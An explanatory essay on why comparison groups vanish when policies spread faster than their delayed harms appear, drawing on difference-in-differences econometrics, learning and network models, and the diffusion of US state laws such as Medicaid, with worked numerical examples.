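# Vanishing comparison groups: how copying, migration and convergence remove the untreated before delayed harms appear

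## Comparison groups and delayed harm

A comparison group consists of people or communities that go without a change while others adopt it. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened to the adopters without the change. The group need only last a short time if a harm appears quickly, but some harms take a decade or more. Over that period, a new law, technology or way of life that looks good in its early years rarely stays in one place. Other communities copy it, and people move to where it is in force. By the time the harm appears, there may be no community left without the change, and nobody can then easily establish the cause or point to a place that does well the old way.

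Testing a policy in one state protects the others only if they wait to see its effects before adopting it. Justice Louis Brandeis's well-known argument for local experiment leaves out this condition. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court of the United States struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Brandeis wrote in dissent that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try out social and economic novelties "without risk to the rest of the country". But if forty other states copied Oklahoma's law in its second year and the harm appeared in the tenth, all forty-one states would suffer it.

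Brandeis recognised that new policies could do harm. Some businessmen of the day wanted to require a similar licence for new investment in any industry with too much capacity, and he warned that this remedy "might bring evils worse than the present disease". But he wanted both "the States and the Nation" to have the power to experiment, and a nationwide experiment leaves no untreated part of the country for comparison.

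### How an untreated community stands in for the missing one

Researchers in this field borrow terms from medicine, calling a community "treated" if it has the policy or practice in question and "untreated" if it doesn't. The lag is the time between adoption and when a harm or benefit appears. A holdout is a community that stays untreated while others adopt, whether by choice, by accident or because of a rule.

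The effect of a policy on a treated community is the difference between what happened there and what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which economists call the counterfactual. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) treats recovering it as the method's main problem.

The usual way to recover it is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the untreated places from the change in the treated places over the same period. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between places, such as one having always been richer. Subtracting the untreated places' change removes whatever affected all places equally. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most common research design for causal questions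 in the social sciences today.

The most important assumption of difference-in-differences is "parallel trends", meaning that without the policy, the average outcome in the treated places would have changed by as much as it did in the untreated ones. The method also assumes that people do not react to the policy before it takes effect, and that a policy in one place does not affect outcomes in another.

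### An example with two communities

Suppose two communities, A and D, score their children's health every year, and a higher score is better. Better food and medicine raise the score by 1 point a year in both. A new policy then becomes available. For the first ten years after a community adopts it, the community's score is 2 points higher than it would otherwise be. After that, slow damage outweighs the benefit, and the score is 4 points lower than it would otherwise be. A adopts the policy in year 1, and all gains are measured from year 0.

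Suppose D never adopts the policy. In year 5, A has gained 7 points and D has gained 5, so the estimated effect is plus 2, which is correct. By year 12, D has gained 12 points, all from the shared trend. A, now eleven years into the policy, has gained 8, so the estimate is minus 4. This is also correct, and the harm can be measured because D is still untreated.

Now suppose that D sees A doing better in the early years and adopts the policy in year 8. By year 12, D has had the policy for four years and is still benefiting from its early effect, so it has gained 14 points. The gap between A and D is minus 6 points. This gap compares long exposure with short exposure rather than with no policy, so treating it as the policy's effect would overstate the harm by half.

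If A and D both adopt the policy in year 1, both have gained 8 points by year 12 and there is no gap between them. People in both places notice that something went wrong, since both scores dropped from 12 in year 10 to 7 in year 11. But the drop came everywhere at once, as it would in an epidemic or a recession. A defender of the policy can maintain that it still adds its 2 points and that some outside blow took 6 points off everybody in year 11. That account reproduces every figure in both communities (11 plus 2 minus 6 is 7, and a year later 12 plus 2 minus 6 is 8). Measuring A and D more carefully will not settle the matter, because the scores would be the same whether the policy or an outside blow caused the drop.

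| When D adopts | A's gain by year 12 | D's gain by year 12 | Gap (A minus D) | What the gap compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 12 | −4 | Eleven years' exposure with none |
| Year 8 | 8 | 14 | −6 | Eleven years' exposure with four |
| Year 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Equal exposure |

### When every community has adopted

Communities seldom adopt a policy on the same day. When they adopt it at different times and then keep it, economists call this staggered adoption. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) mentions American counties that installed enhanced 911 emergency-call technology one after another. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (Callaway and Tsyawo, 2023) also applies the term to changes with permanent effects, such as a hospital stay, after which a person counts as treated for good. Similarly,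 a community that repeals a policy with lasting effects does not become an untreated comparison group on the day of repeal.

The limit on what staggered adoption can teach comes from simple algebra. Write a community's score in a given year as the sum of its own starting level, the movement that everybody shared up to that year, and the effect of the policy:

score = starting level + shared movement + effect

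An untreated community has no effect term, so its score gives the shared movement directly, and subtracting that movement gives the effect in the treated communities. Once every community has adopted the policy, every score combines the shared movement with an effect. Adding 6 points to every effect in year 12 and subtracting 6 from the shared movement would leave all the scores unchanged, so comparison can no longer recover the policy's effect relative to no policy. It can still recover the difference between two communities' effects, such as the minus 6 in the example. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) point out in a footnote to *Revisiting Event Study Designs* that this difference can be known even when neither effect is.

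Borusyak and colleagues also prove that if every community eventually adopts the policy, parallel trends and the absence of early reactions are not enough to identify any average effect at exposures at least as long as the gap between the earliest and latest adoptions. With A adopting in year 1 and D in year 8, that gap is seven years. Comparison can therefore measure the policy's effects over at most six years of exposure, but the harm takes ten to appear. If D had waited until year 12, there would have been one year, year 11, in which A's score of 7 could be compared with an untreated score of 11, revealing the 4-point harm. A comparison group must stay untreated for longer than the lag, and adopting one year too early prevents this measurement just as adopting five years too early does.

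A policy's effect is even harder to identify if people may react before the policy arrives. Borusyak and colleagues plot two units, one treated in period 2 and the other in period 4, whose outcomes both rise by the same amount each period. The data fit equally well with a common trend and no policy effect, or with no trend and a rise that comes entirely from people preparing for the policy and then responding to it.

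More flexible statistical methods do not solve this problem. Callaway and Tsyawo built a method for cases where parallel trends fail, but they note that no strategy that relies on a comparison group can recover effects for the period after the last unit adopts. They drop those years from the analysis, and Baker and colleagues recommend doing the same. This is statistically sound, but when a harm is slow to develop, it may also mean dropping the years in which the harm appears.

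### What later adopters can still reveal

If D adopts in year 8, A's effect in year 12 can still be recovered with one further assumption, that the policy's effect depends only on how many years a community has had it. In year 5, A had four years of exposure and D had none, so the gap showed that four years of exposure has an effect of plus 2. In year 12, D has four years of exposure. If the effect on D is also plus 2, adding 2 to the gap of minus 6 gives an effect on A of minus 4, which is correct.

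Borusyak and colleagues describe this calculation mostly as a danger, because common regression methods do it implicitly. If the early effect differs between the two communities, the estimate is wrong. If the policy did nothing for D in its first four years, for example, D would have gained 12 points by year 12 and the gap would be minus 4. Adding the 2 points taken from A's early years gives minus 2, half the true harm. Early effects may differ because the places that adopt first have the most to gain, or because late adopters get a revised version of the policy.

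Still, the assumption is not outlandish. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, object to methods that place no restrictions on how effects vary, because such research is usually meant to predict what a policy will do in other places and at other times. A legislature that copies its neighbour's policy because the neighbour prospered has already assumed something similar, so it can hardly reject the assumption when the evidence is the neighbour's later decline.

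Different adoption dates also help show whether the policy caused the harm. If D keeps the policy, its score will fall from 19 to 14 in year 18, ten years after D adopted it, just as A's fell in year 11. General conditions at the time could explain A's fall alone. They are a much less plausible explanation for two falls seven years apart, each ten years after adoption, and become less plausible still as more communities adopt on scattered dates. The spread of a policy therefore destroys the evidence only when it is fast and simultaneous. However, D's fall provides evidence only after D has been harmed.

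Imposing the assumption carelessly can make a delayed harm count in the policy's favour. For years economists estimated the effects of staggered policies with a regression that fits a level for each place, a shared change for each year and a single effect for the policy. Borusyak and colleagues calculate what this regression estimates when one community adopts in period 2, another adopts in period 3, and the data end there. The estimate equals the early adopter's initial effect, plus half the late adopter's initial effect, minus half the early adopter's later effect. If a policy's effect is +2 in its first period and −4 in its second, the three observed effects average zero, but the regression returns 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. This happens because the regression uses the early adopter as a comparison group for the late one, which econometricians call a "forbidden comparison". The early adopter's decline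 then makes the policy look better for the late adopter.

In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-estimated 1,430 published staggered-adoption results from 116 papers in ten economics journals, using the old regression and two newer methods that avoid forbidden comparisons. The sign changed in 14.9% of the comparisons with one newer method and 12.0% with the other, though some of these changes were noise. Only 3.9% and 2.8% had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the estimates, which is fairly reassuring about the old regression.

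Hull's evidence is less reassuring about vanishing comparison groups, because in the sample they had mostly not vanished. On average, about 40% of the units in a study never received the treatment, and only 7% had it from the start. For one of the newer methods, studies with more never-treated units also showed fewer sign changes. The sample includes only studies that journals accepted and whose data Hull could obtain. A policy that reached everyone within a few years would rarely produce such a study, so the 40% is not a reliable estimate of the share of communities that usually remain untreated.

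Even if a holdout survives, effects that appear after a long lag are hard to measure. Baker and colleagues observe that measuring an effect after five years requires parallel trends to hold in every one of those years, a stronger assumption than a one-year effect needs. Arkhangelsky and Imbens think the assumption is unlikely to hold for a large number of units over any extended period. Suppose D never adopts the policy, but its score grows by half a point a year for unrelated reasons, while A's underlying trend is a full point a year. The estimate is then off by 1 point after two years and by 6 after twelve. By year twelve, D has gained 6 points and A has gained 8, so a policy that lowered A's score by 4 points appears to have raised it by 2.

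### Two losses, and three ways to incur them

When the last holdout adopts a policy, a society loses the means of showing what caused a later decline. It also loses protection, because nobody escapes the harm and no community remains where the older arrangement still works and people know how to run it. Statisticians write mostly about the first loss, but the second may well matter more to the people affected, since proof that the policy did the damage is of limited use to a society that no longer knows how to live without it.

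An untreated group can stop protecting people from harm and still leave useful evidence, or the other way around. When D adopts the policy in year 8 and declines in year 18, the protection is gone, but the two declines still make a decent case against the policy. A remote religious community that refuses a new technology may be too unlike a large city to show what the technology did there. Its members still escape the harm, and others could learn from them how to manage without the technology.

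Copying is the most obvious way both losses can happen. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one government's adoption of a policy affects the chance that others adopt it. Such copying can be reasonable. In year 5 of the example, the policy is worth 2 points, so D would be copying a real success. Whether a holdout remains when the harm arrives depends on how quickly the policy spreads relative to how long the harm is delayed. How much governments consider results when they copy one another is a separate question.

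Migration can also empty a comparison group, even if its government never changes a law. Suppose D declines the policy and families leave for A, where children are visibly healthier. Those who leave will differ from those who stay, perhaps because they have more money or healthier children, and this selection lowers D's average score regardless of how the policy affects a child. The departures also violate the requirement that one place's policy not affect its neighbour's outcomes. D remains an untreated community, but it is now a poor comparison. If enough people leave, its schools and clinics close, and it is no longer a working alternative either.

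The third route is a central authority requiring every community to adopt. It is the quickest, because all of them adopt at once, as when A and D both adopt in year 1. The United States came close to this with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Affordable Care Act originally required every state to extend Medicaid to more adults in 2014. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the act but made the extension optional. By 2024, according to Baker and colleagues, ten states with about a quarter of the country's working-age adults had still not adopted it. If the act had taken effect as written, no state would have been without the extension after 2014. The ruling allowed Baker and colleagues to compare death rates in 978 counties that gained the extension in 2014 with those in 1,222 counties that still lacked it five years later.

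## Models of groups that settle on one option too early

Unless a court steps in, as the Supreme Court did over Medicaid, whether a comparison group survives depends on how communities learn from one another. Theorists of learning often start from the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. Playing the machine that seems worse may cost the gambler money, but it is the only way to learn more about it.

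March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration (search, experimentation and risk taking) from exploitation (refinement, production and efficiency). He argued that groups that learn from experience drift towards exploitation because its returns are more certain and arrive sooner. He thought this drift was likely to be "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run". It ends in premature convergence, where the group settles on one option before it has learned enough about the others.

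### Fifty communities and a delayed loss

Suppose fifty communities can choose between an old option and a new one. A community using the old option scores 0 points a year. One that adopts the new option gains 1 point a year for the first ten years and loses 3 points a year after that. If it keeps the new option for fourteen years, it ends up worse off than a community that never tried it.

One community adopts the new option in year 1. All fifty communities can see one another's payoffs, and each uses whichever option produced the best payoff anywhere in the previous year. The other 49 therefore adopt the new option in year 2. In year 11 the pioneer loses 3 points, but it stays with the new option because the others are still earning 1 point each from it. In year 12 the others lose 3 points too. From then on the best payoff anywhere is minus 3, and no community returns to the old option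 because nobody is using it and so there is no better payoff to copy. After twenty years the fifty communities have a combined net loss of 853 points.

Now suppose that five of the fifty communities stay on the old option whatever happens. Events run as before until year 12, when the other 45 lose 3 points each and the five holdouts get 0. The best recent payoff is now 0, so the 45 return to the old option in year 13. If their losses stop then, the group finishes twenty years with a gain of 312 points. Each holdout, however, misses the 7 points that a typical follower gained from ten good years and one bad one.

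The result depends heavily on whether the losses stop. If ten years of exposure causes permanent damage, the 45 communities gain nothing by going back, and the group loses 768 points instead of 853. All 85 points saved come from the five holdouts, who avoided the damage.

### The race between spread and lag

Fifty communities rarely copy a pioneer within a year. New practices more often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few communities remain to convert. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this shape. It assumes that the ratio of adopters to holdouts grows at a constant rate, r. With 1 adopter among 50, the ratio starts at 1 to 49, and after t years it is e^(rt)/49. Since adopters and holdouts always add up to 50, the number of holdouts follows:

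untreated communities in year t = 50 / (1 + e^(rt)/49)

While adopters are rare, r is roughly the rate at which their number grows. At r = 0.5 they multiply by about 1.6 a year, and at r = 1 by about 2.6. The harm in the example takes ten years to appear, so the comparison depends on how many communities are still untreated in year 10.

| Rate of spread (r) | Years until half have adopted | Untreated in year 10 | Years until one is left |
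|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.0 | 35 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 12 | 15.6 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 0 | 7.8 |

A single holdout is left when the ratio of adopters to holdouts has risen from 1:49 to 49:1. By then e^(rt) has reached 49 × 49, or 2,401, which takes about 7.8/r years. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the comparison group disappears first when r is above roughly 0.78 per year. If it takes twenty years, half that rate is enough.

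Half the communities have adopted when the ratio is 1 to 1, and the curve takes as long to get from there to the last holdout as it took to get there from the first adopter. So if half the communities have adopted before half the lag is over, the last holdout will be gone before the harm appears. This rule of thumb needs no estimate of r and holds for any number of communities, provided that only one adopts at the start. Increasing the number of communities a hundredfold, from 50 to 5,000, only slightly more than doubles the time until one holdout is left, from 7.8/r to 17.0/r.

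The logistic curve probably overstates how likely the last few communities are to adopt, because it assumes all fifty are equally willing to adopt in the end. Real populations often include some that refuse for reasons unrelated to results. But the curve also leaves out migration, which can empty a community that never adopts.

### When choices hide the evidence behind them

The fifty communities above looked at payoffs, but a government often sees only that its neighbours have adopted a policy and has to guess what they knew. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how such guesses can lead to bad choices even if everyone reasons well. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has watched earlier choices does best to follow them, regardless of his own information.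 Abhijit Banerjee published a related model of herding in the same year.

In a simple model, two matching choices are enough to start a cascade. Suppose communities choose one after another between two options that seem equally promising beforehand. Each runs a private trial that points to the better option two times in three, and each sees what its predecessors chose but not what their trials found. The first community follows its own trial. If the second's trial favors the other option, the two results cancel out, and we assume the second follows its own. But if the first two make the same choice, the third should follow them even if its own trial disagrees, because two results outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have followed whatever its trial found, so it learns nothing from the third's choice and should follow too. The same reasoning applies to every later community.

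The first two trials are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two communities start afresh. The whole group therefore ends up on the worse option one time in five. If all fifty communities had published their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 99 times in 100. In a cascade, fifty adoptions may rest on only two trials, even though they look like fifty independent endorsements.

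Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. In the calculation above, publishing one more trial result that contradicts the herd is enough to make the next community's own trial matter again. Publication can help because a cascade hides evidence that communities already hold. When a harm is delayed, there is no such evidence during the first ten years of the new option. Every honest trial in that period shows a higher payoff from the new option, so publishing all of them would only speed up its adoption. Cascades help to explain how a policy can spread faster than the evidence for it, but the communities in the payoff example chose wrongly despite having accurate and complete information about the years they had observed.

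### Agreement without accuracy

March built a simulation in which agreement prevents a group from learning. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people in an organisation each begin with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation also has an official code of beliefs, which starts out blank. In each period, people adopt the code's position on a fact with some probability, and the code moves towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting.

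The people and the code always ended up agreeing on everything, but what they agreed on was not always correct. When people adopted the code quickly, they reached agreement sooner but knew less at the end. The code could improve only by learning from people who disagreed with it, and quick learners stopped disagreeing before the code had learned what they knew. Results were best when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly.

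March then mixed fast learners, who adopted the code's view with probability 0.9 per period, with slow learners, whose probability was 0.1. The mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. March saw no obvious reason why anyone would choose to be a slow learner in such a group. The five holdouts in the payoff example face the same difficulty, since they provide the comparison but miss the 7 points.

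The problem gets worse if reality changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without new members, the organisation's knowledge rose for a while and then decayed until its beliefs were no better than guesses, because everyone agreed and the code had no different beliefs to learn from. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced an average of a tenth of the members in each period, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they were wrong about different things.

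Nobody in March's model observes reality directly, so the organisation can go on being wrong without feeling any consequences. Because a community that loses 3 points a year does feel them, the simulation exaggerates how long people would remain content with a harmful option. It is a better guide to what they know about the option they gave up, which may have improved or deteriorated since anyone last used it.

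### Whether communities should communicate less

One possible remedy for premature agreement is to slow the exchange of information. This idea has received most attention in network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) describes as the study of how the structure of social networks affects the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon. The best-known result comes from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007).

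Zollman begins with four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it, while the two pessimists stay with the familiar treatment and so produce no evidence about the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better but both tests come out slightly against it, which happens with probability 0.16 in this example. After all four have seen both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them will now test the new treatment, so the group never learns that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test.

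The general model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. They proved that an infinite line of learners who each see only their two immediate neighbors is certain to find the better option under mild conditions. Adding a small "royal family" whose results everyone can see removes the guarantee, because one run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead everyone. A state that every other government watches could have a similar effect.

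Zollman simulated groups of researchers in three arrangements: a cycle, in which each researcher sees two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one researcher whom everybody sees; and a complete network, in which everybody sees everybody. In 10,000 runs for each group size, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was fastest and the cycle slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In networks of six, about four times as many researchers switched after disappointing results in the complete network as in the most reliable sparse one.

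Researchers in Zollman's model wrongly abandon a good new option, whereas delayed harm leads the fifty communities to wrongly adopt a bad one. In his model a group never settles permanently on a bad new treatment, because anyone who uses it keeps producing evidence against it. When the harm takes ten years to appear, that evidence is missing for ten years. So if sparse communication helps with delayed harm, it must do so by slowing the treatment's spread.

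Letting communities see only their neighbours slows the spread, but this may not help. If the fifty communities form a ring, and each copies the best payoff of the previous year among itself and its two neighbours, the new option spreads by one community in each direction every year. In year 11, when the pioneer first loses 3 points, 29 communities are still untreated. But the untreated communities at the edge see only adopters that are still in their good years, so they keep adopting. The harmed communities in the middle see only other adopters, so they never go back. The last untreated community adopts in year 26. For the fifteen years before that, the ring contained both harmed and untreated communities, but no community could compare the two.

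Publishing the results to everyone, with adoption just as slow, would make a large difference. If every community compared the two options' average payoffs across the whole ring, the new option would fall behind in year 14, when 23 communities were still untreated. The communities needed slow copying and fast reporting, but a sparse network slows both.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reached a compatible conclusion by rerunning Zollman's model over a wider range of settings. In his original simulations the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, so the two were extremely hard to tell apart. In groups of ten, with each member making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. In groups of 100, with Zollman's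 original success rates, the complete network settled on the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle 1,977.

Sparse communication helped only when the group was small, its members collected little data in each round, or the options were nearly equal, all of which make learning hard. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues preferred other remedies. A group can avoid settling too early if some members are stubborn or keep trying both options, while everyone still sees all the data. In their 2016 preprint, they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published article, they wrote more mildly that the results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree.

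Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which members usually choose the option with the best average record but sometimes try the other at random. Groups did better in the cycle network when members rarely experimented, and in the complete network when they experimented often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. The pattern nonetheless fits the fifty communities, where good communication helped only if someone was still using the old option.

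It is less clear whether delayed harm is one of the difficult cases in which sparse networks help. In Zollman's model, more data always makes the problem easier, but in the first ten years of the new option, before its harm appears, more data makes people more confident in a wrong conclusion. None of these simulations includes a lag, so their results cannot be used to determine how much communication is best when a harm takes years to appear.

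Experiments with people suggest treating facts and solutions separately. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave complex problems to networks of 16 people. People in densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with one another, found more varied information but developed less varied theories. For communities, a policy's results are like the information, and the policy itself is like the theory. An experiment that Rosenstock and colleagues cite also found that less connected groups seemed to do better on difficult searches. These were laboratory puzzles with quick feedback, so they support the distinction but don't show that treating facts and solutions separately would work for governments over decades.

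### What people learn about the option they abandoned

Learning from experience also tends to correct overestimates while leaving underestimates in place. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, illustrates it with restaurants. People who overrate a restaurant go back and find out that it is worse than they thought, but people who underrate one after a poor meal stay away and never discover that it is better.

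Half of this fits delayed harm well. The fifty communities overrate the new option, but they discover their mistake because they keep using it. Premature convergence is less dangerous in that respect than it looks, since people will eventually feel a serious harm even if no comparison group survives. The old option, however, is like the restaurant that nobody visits. Its reputation rests on how well it worked before everyone left, and nobody is collecting evidence on how well it would work now.

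Remembering earlier payoffs could in principle replace the five holdouts as a comparison. The communities in the payoff example were stuck because their rule used only the previous year's payoffs. If they had remembered that the old option yielded 0, they would have gone back to it as soon as the new one yielded minus 3. But this works only if the old option would still yield 0. If conditions have worsened so much that it would now yield minus 4, going back would leave each community one point a year worse off, and with no untreated communities left, there is no direct way to check what the old option would now yield.

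The analogy is weaker on what happens next, because a diner who avoids a restaurant is satisfied with the alternatives and has no reason to reconsider, while a community that loses 3 points a year has a strong one. March describes research in which people search little while their favourite option meets their target, and search harder once it falls short. On that view, some harmed community would try the old option again, and the others could copy that community if it recovered.

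However, such a trial may make the old option look worse than it is. March pointed out that people get better at whatever they practise, so competence in an inferior activity can crowd out a superior one. A community that returns after fifteen years may have lost the staff, equipment and habits that once made the old option work. Lasting damage from the new option would also distort the trial. If losses continue for several years after the community switches back, its neighbours will see it doing badly under the old option. If they choose what to copy by recent payoffs, they will conclude that the old option is no better.

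Keeping a few communities on the old option avoids both problems, provided the number doesn't shrink whenever the old option looks bad. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the hot stove effect to learners who use an option less often when it seems inferior but don't drop it. Their estimate of that option then rests on a smaller sample, so it is less reliable and takes longer to recover from an unlucky run. Suppose five communities still use the old option, have two poor years by chance, and four of them switch to the new one. Evidence about the old option now comes from a single community, and any bad luck there would seem to confirm that the option is worse. Keeping a fixed share of communities on the old option prevents this, because the amount of evidence about it no longer depends on how good it looks. How large the share should be depends on how much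 payoffs vary from year to year.

### Communities that expect a delay

So far, all the communities have treated last year's payoff as the whole result of their choice. In a bandit problem with delayed feedback, the learner knows that part of the result is still to come. If the fifty communities had known that harms could take ten years to appear, they could have waited for the pioneer's eleventh year before deciding.

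The table compares this policy with the two earlier ones by their totals for all fifty communities over twenty years. It shows the totals if the harm stops when a community switches back, if the harm lasts forever, and if the harm never appears and the new option keeps yielding 1 point a year.

| Policy | Harm stops on return | Harm is permanent | No harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best recent payoff | −853 | −853 | 951 |
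| Copy, but keep five holdouts | 312 | −768 | 856 |
| Wait for the pioneer's eleventh year | 7 | −20 | 461 |

If the new option is harmless, a learner that allows for the delay loses some benefit by waiting. The 49 communities that wait miss ten good years each, or 490 points in all. That loss stays at 490 points however long the model runs, whereas a short-sighted learner can leave communities stuck indefinitely on a harmful option, losing another 150 points every year.

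Keeping five holdouts is much better than waiting if the harm stops when people go back, whether or not the new option turns out to be harmful. Most communities with holdouts benefit in the early years and go back soon after the harm begins. If the harm is permanent, holdouts reveal it too late to protect everyone else, and only waiting prevents the damage. Over twenty years, if the option does permanent harm, a community that copies the pioneer at once loses 17 points. If the option is harmless, that community gains 10 points more than one that waited. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the chance of permanent harm is above about 37%. Over thirty years the threshold falls to about 18%, because the losses have longer to accumulate.

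These figures assume that the communities know how long the lag is. Usually nobody does, and people who wait five years for a harm that takes ten will see only good results. But even a wait that is too short can help communities that sort results by length of exposure. If they adopt five years after the pioneer, its decline will come five years before theirs, which gives them time to stop.

In the original example the followers were only one year behind the pioneer, but even that gave them enough warning. When the pioneer lost 3 points in its eleventh year, the others were about to enter theirs. If they had remembered that the old option paid 0 and gone back to it at once, the group would have gained 497 points without any holdouts. They ignored the warning because their rule was to copy the best recent payoff. In practice, one bad year in one community is weak evidence, and most governments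 would want to see several early adopters decline before they acted.

Communities may also fully understand the delay and still copy too soon. If the harm stops when a community returns to its old practice, the community does best by adopting immediately while others hold out, because it gets the ten good years and can still learn from the holdouts when the bad years start. Every community can reason this way, and if they all do, there will be no holdouts to learn from.

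## How laws spread between American states: Medicaid in 1966 and 2014

In the models, the comparison group's survival depended on how fast communities copied one another and what they looked at when deciding whether to copy. Researchers have measured both in the American states. Most state laws stop spreading well before every state has them, so the states have kept their comparison groups better than the fifty communities in the example did. But a few laws reach every state quickly, and Medicaid has spread both ways. Nearly every state adopted the original programme within four years of its launch in 1966, while ten states were still refusing its 2014 expansion a decade later.

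### Why one state copies another

*The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) traced 88 programmes, from highway departments to arts councils, that at least twenty states had enacted by 1965. For each programme, Walker gave the first state to adopt it a 0, the last a 1, and every other state the fraction of the total time that had passed when it adopted. A state's innovation score was one minus its average, so higher scores meant earlier adoption. New York scored highest, at 0.656, and Mississippi lowest, at 0.298, although Mississippi was the first state to adopt a general sales tax.

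Walker thought that officials receive far more information than they can digest and therefore decide by analogy, looking for another state that seems to have solved a similar problem. Twenty states copied California's 1931 fair trade law, a price-control measure, almost word for word, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors.

Walker argued that once many states have a programme, people come to think every state ought to have it, and it acquires "a momentum of its own". Walter Edge, governor of New Jersey in the 1940s, wrote that he would have preferred to study an anti-discrimination law for longer, but New York had passed one and delay would have looked like a political manoeuvre. In Connecticut in the 1950s, one of the strongest arguments for holding primary elections was that every other state held them. The last state without a programme is under the most pressure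 to adopt it, though it is also the most useful comparison for researchers.

When a government adopts a policy, its neighbours can become more likely to adopt it too, for several reasons that are hard to tell apart from outside. Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. In learning, officials judge that the policy worked elsewhere. In competition, they worry about losing business or residents to other places. In imitation, they want to resemble a government they admire, whatever the policy does. In coercion, a more powerful government forces them to adopt the policy.

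Shipan and Volden tried to separate the four mechanisms by studying three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had one. They measured competition by comparing a city's population with that of nearby cities that had no restriction and might attract its smokers. They measured coercion by recording state laws, including those that forbade cities to pass their own. They found evidence of all four. Imitation faded soonest, and larger cities were better at learning and less inclined to imitate.

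The mechanisms affect a comparison group differently. Places that imitate others don't wait for results, so the comparison group can disappear before even the early benefits are clear. Competition can slow a policy's spread, as when a city fears that a smoking ban will send its diners to the next town. Coercion can even preserve untreated places. The tobacco industry pressed state legislatures to forbid local anti-smoking laws, which left many cities without them. But North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before its prohibition took effect. The prospect of losing the option led 89 to pass new rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

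### How much success matters

Shipan and Volden's measure of learning counts adoptions rather than good results. They call it the opportunity to learn, and defend it by noting that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health researchers found them effective. They also suggest that officials may read wide adoption without repeal as a sign of success. This shortcut is reasonable when a policy's effects show quickly. But if the harm takes ten years to appear, nobody has a reason to repeal the policy in the first nine, so a cautious neighbour can't infer from the lack of repeals that the policy is safe.

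Volden had looked at success more directly in a 2006 study of children's health insurance, which he and Shipan cite when they list success among the factors that affect a policy's spread. Studies of this type compare pairs of states to see whether one moves its policy towards the other's, as Mallinson and Jansa (2025) explain in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* Researchers can then check whether states move more readily towards those with better results. Even if they do, they can respond only to the results available at the time.

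Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, argue that governments learn from a policy's effect on elections as well as from its effect on the problem. Their example is the Swiss canton of Ticino, where 65.4% of voters approved a ban on burqas, although almost everyone who wore one there was a rich tourist. Politicians in other cantons quickly proposed bans of their own, having learned that the idea was popular. Votes are counted long before a slow harm appears. Gilardi and Wasserfallen add that ideology filters what officials take from the evidence, and that policies spread faster when their consequences are easy to observe. Both points favour a policy with visible early benefits and a hidden later harm.

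The first months of COVID-19 show how the speed of adoption affects what governments can learn. In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden write that stay-at-home orders spread from one state to 38 in little more than two weeks in the spring of 2020, when officials had a plausible theory but almost no evidence. Mask mandates spread from April to August, so states that waited could see what happened in those that had already adopted them. One study estimated that mandates in fifteen early-adopting states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases, and some governors who had opposed mandates then changed their minds. A few months were enough because any effect of masks appears within weeks. If a policy's harm took ten years to appear, the policy would have to spread correspondingly more slowly for later states to learn from earlier ones.

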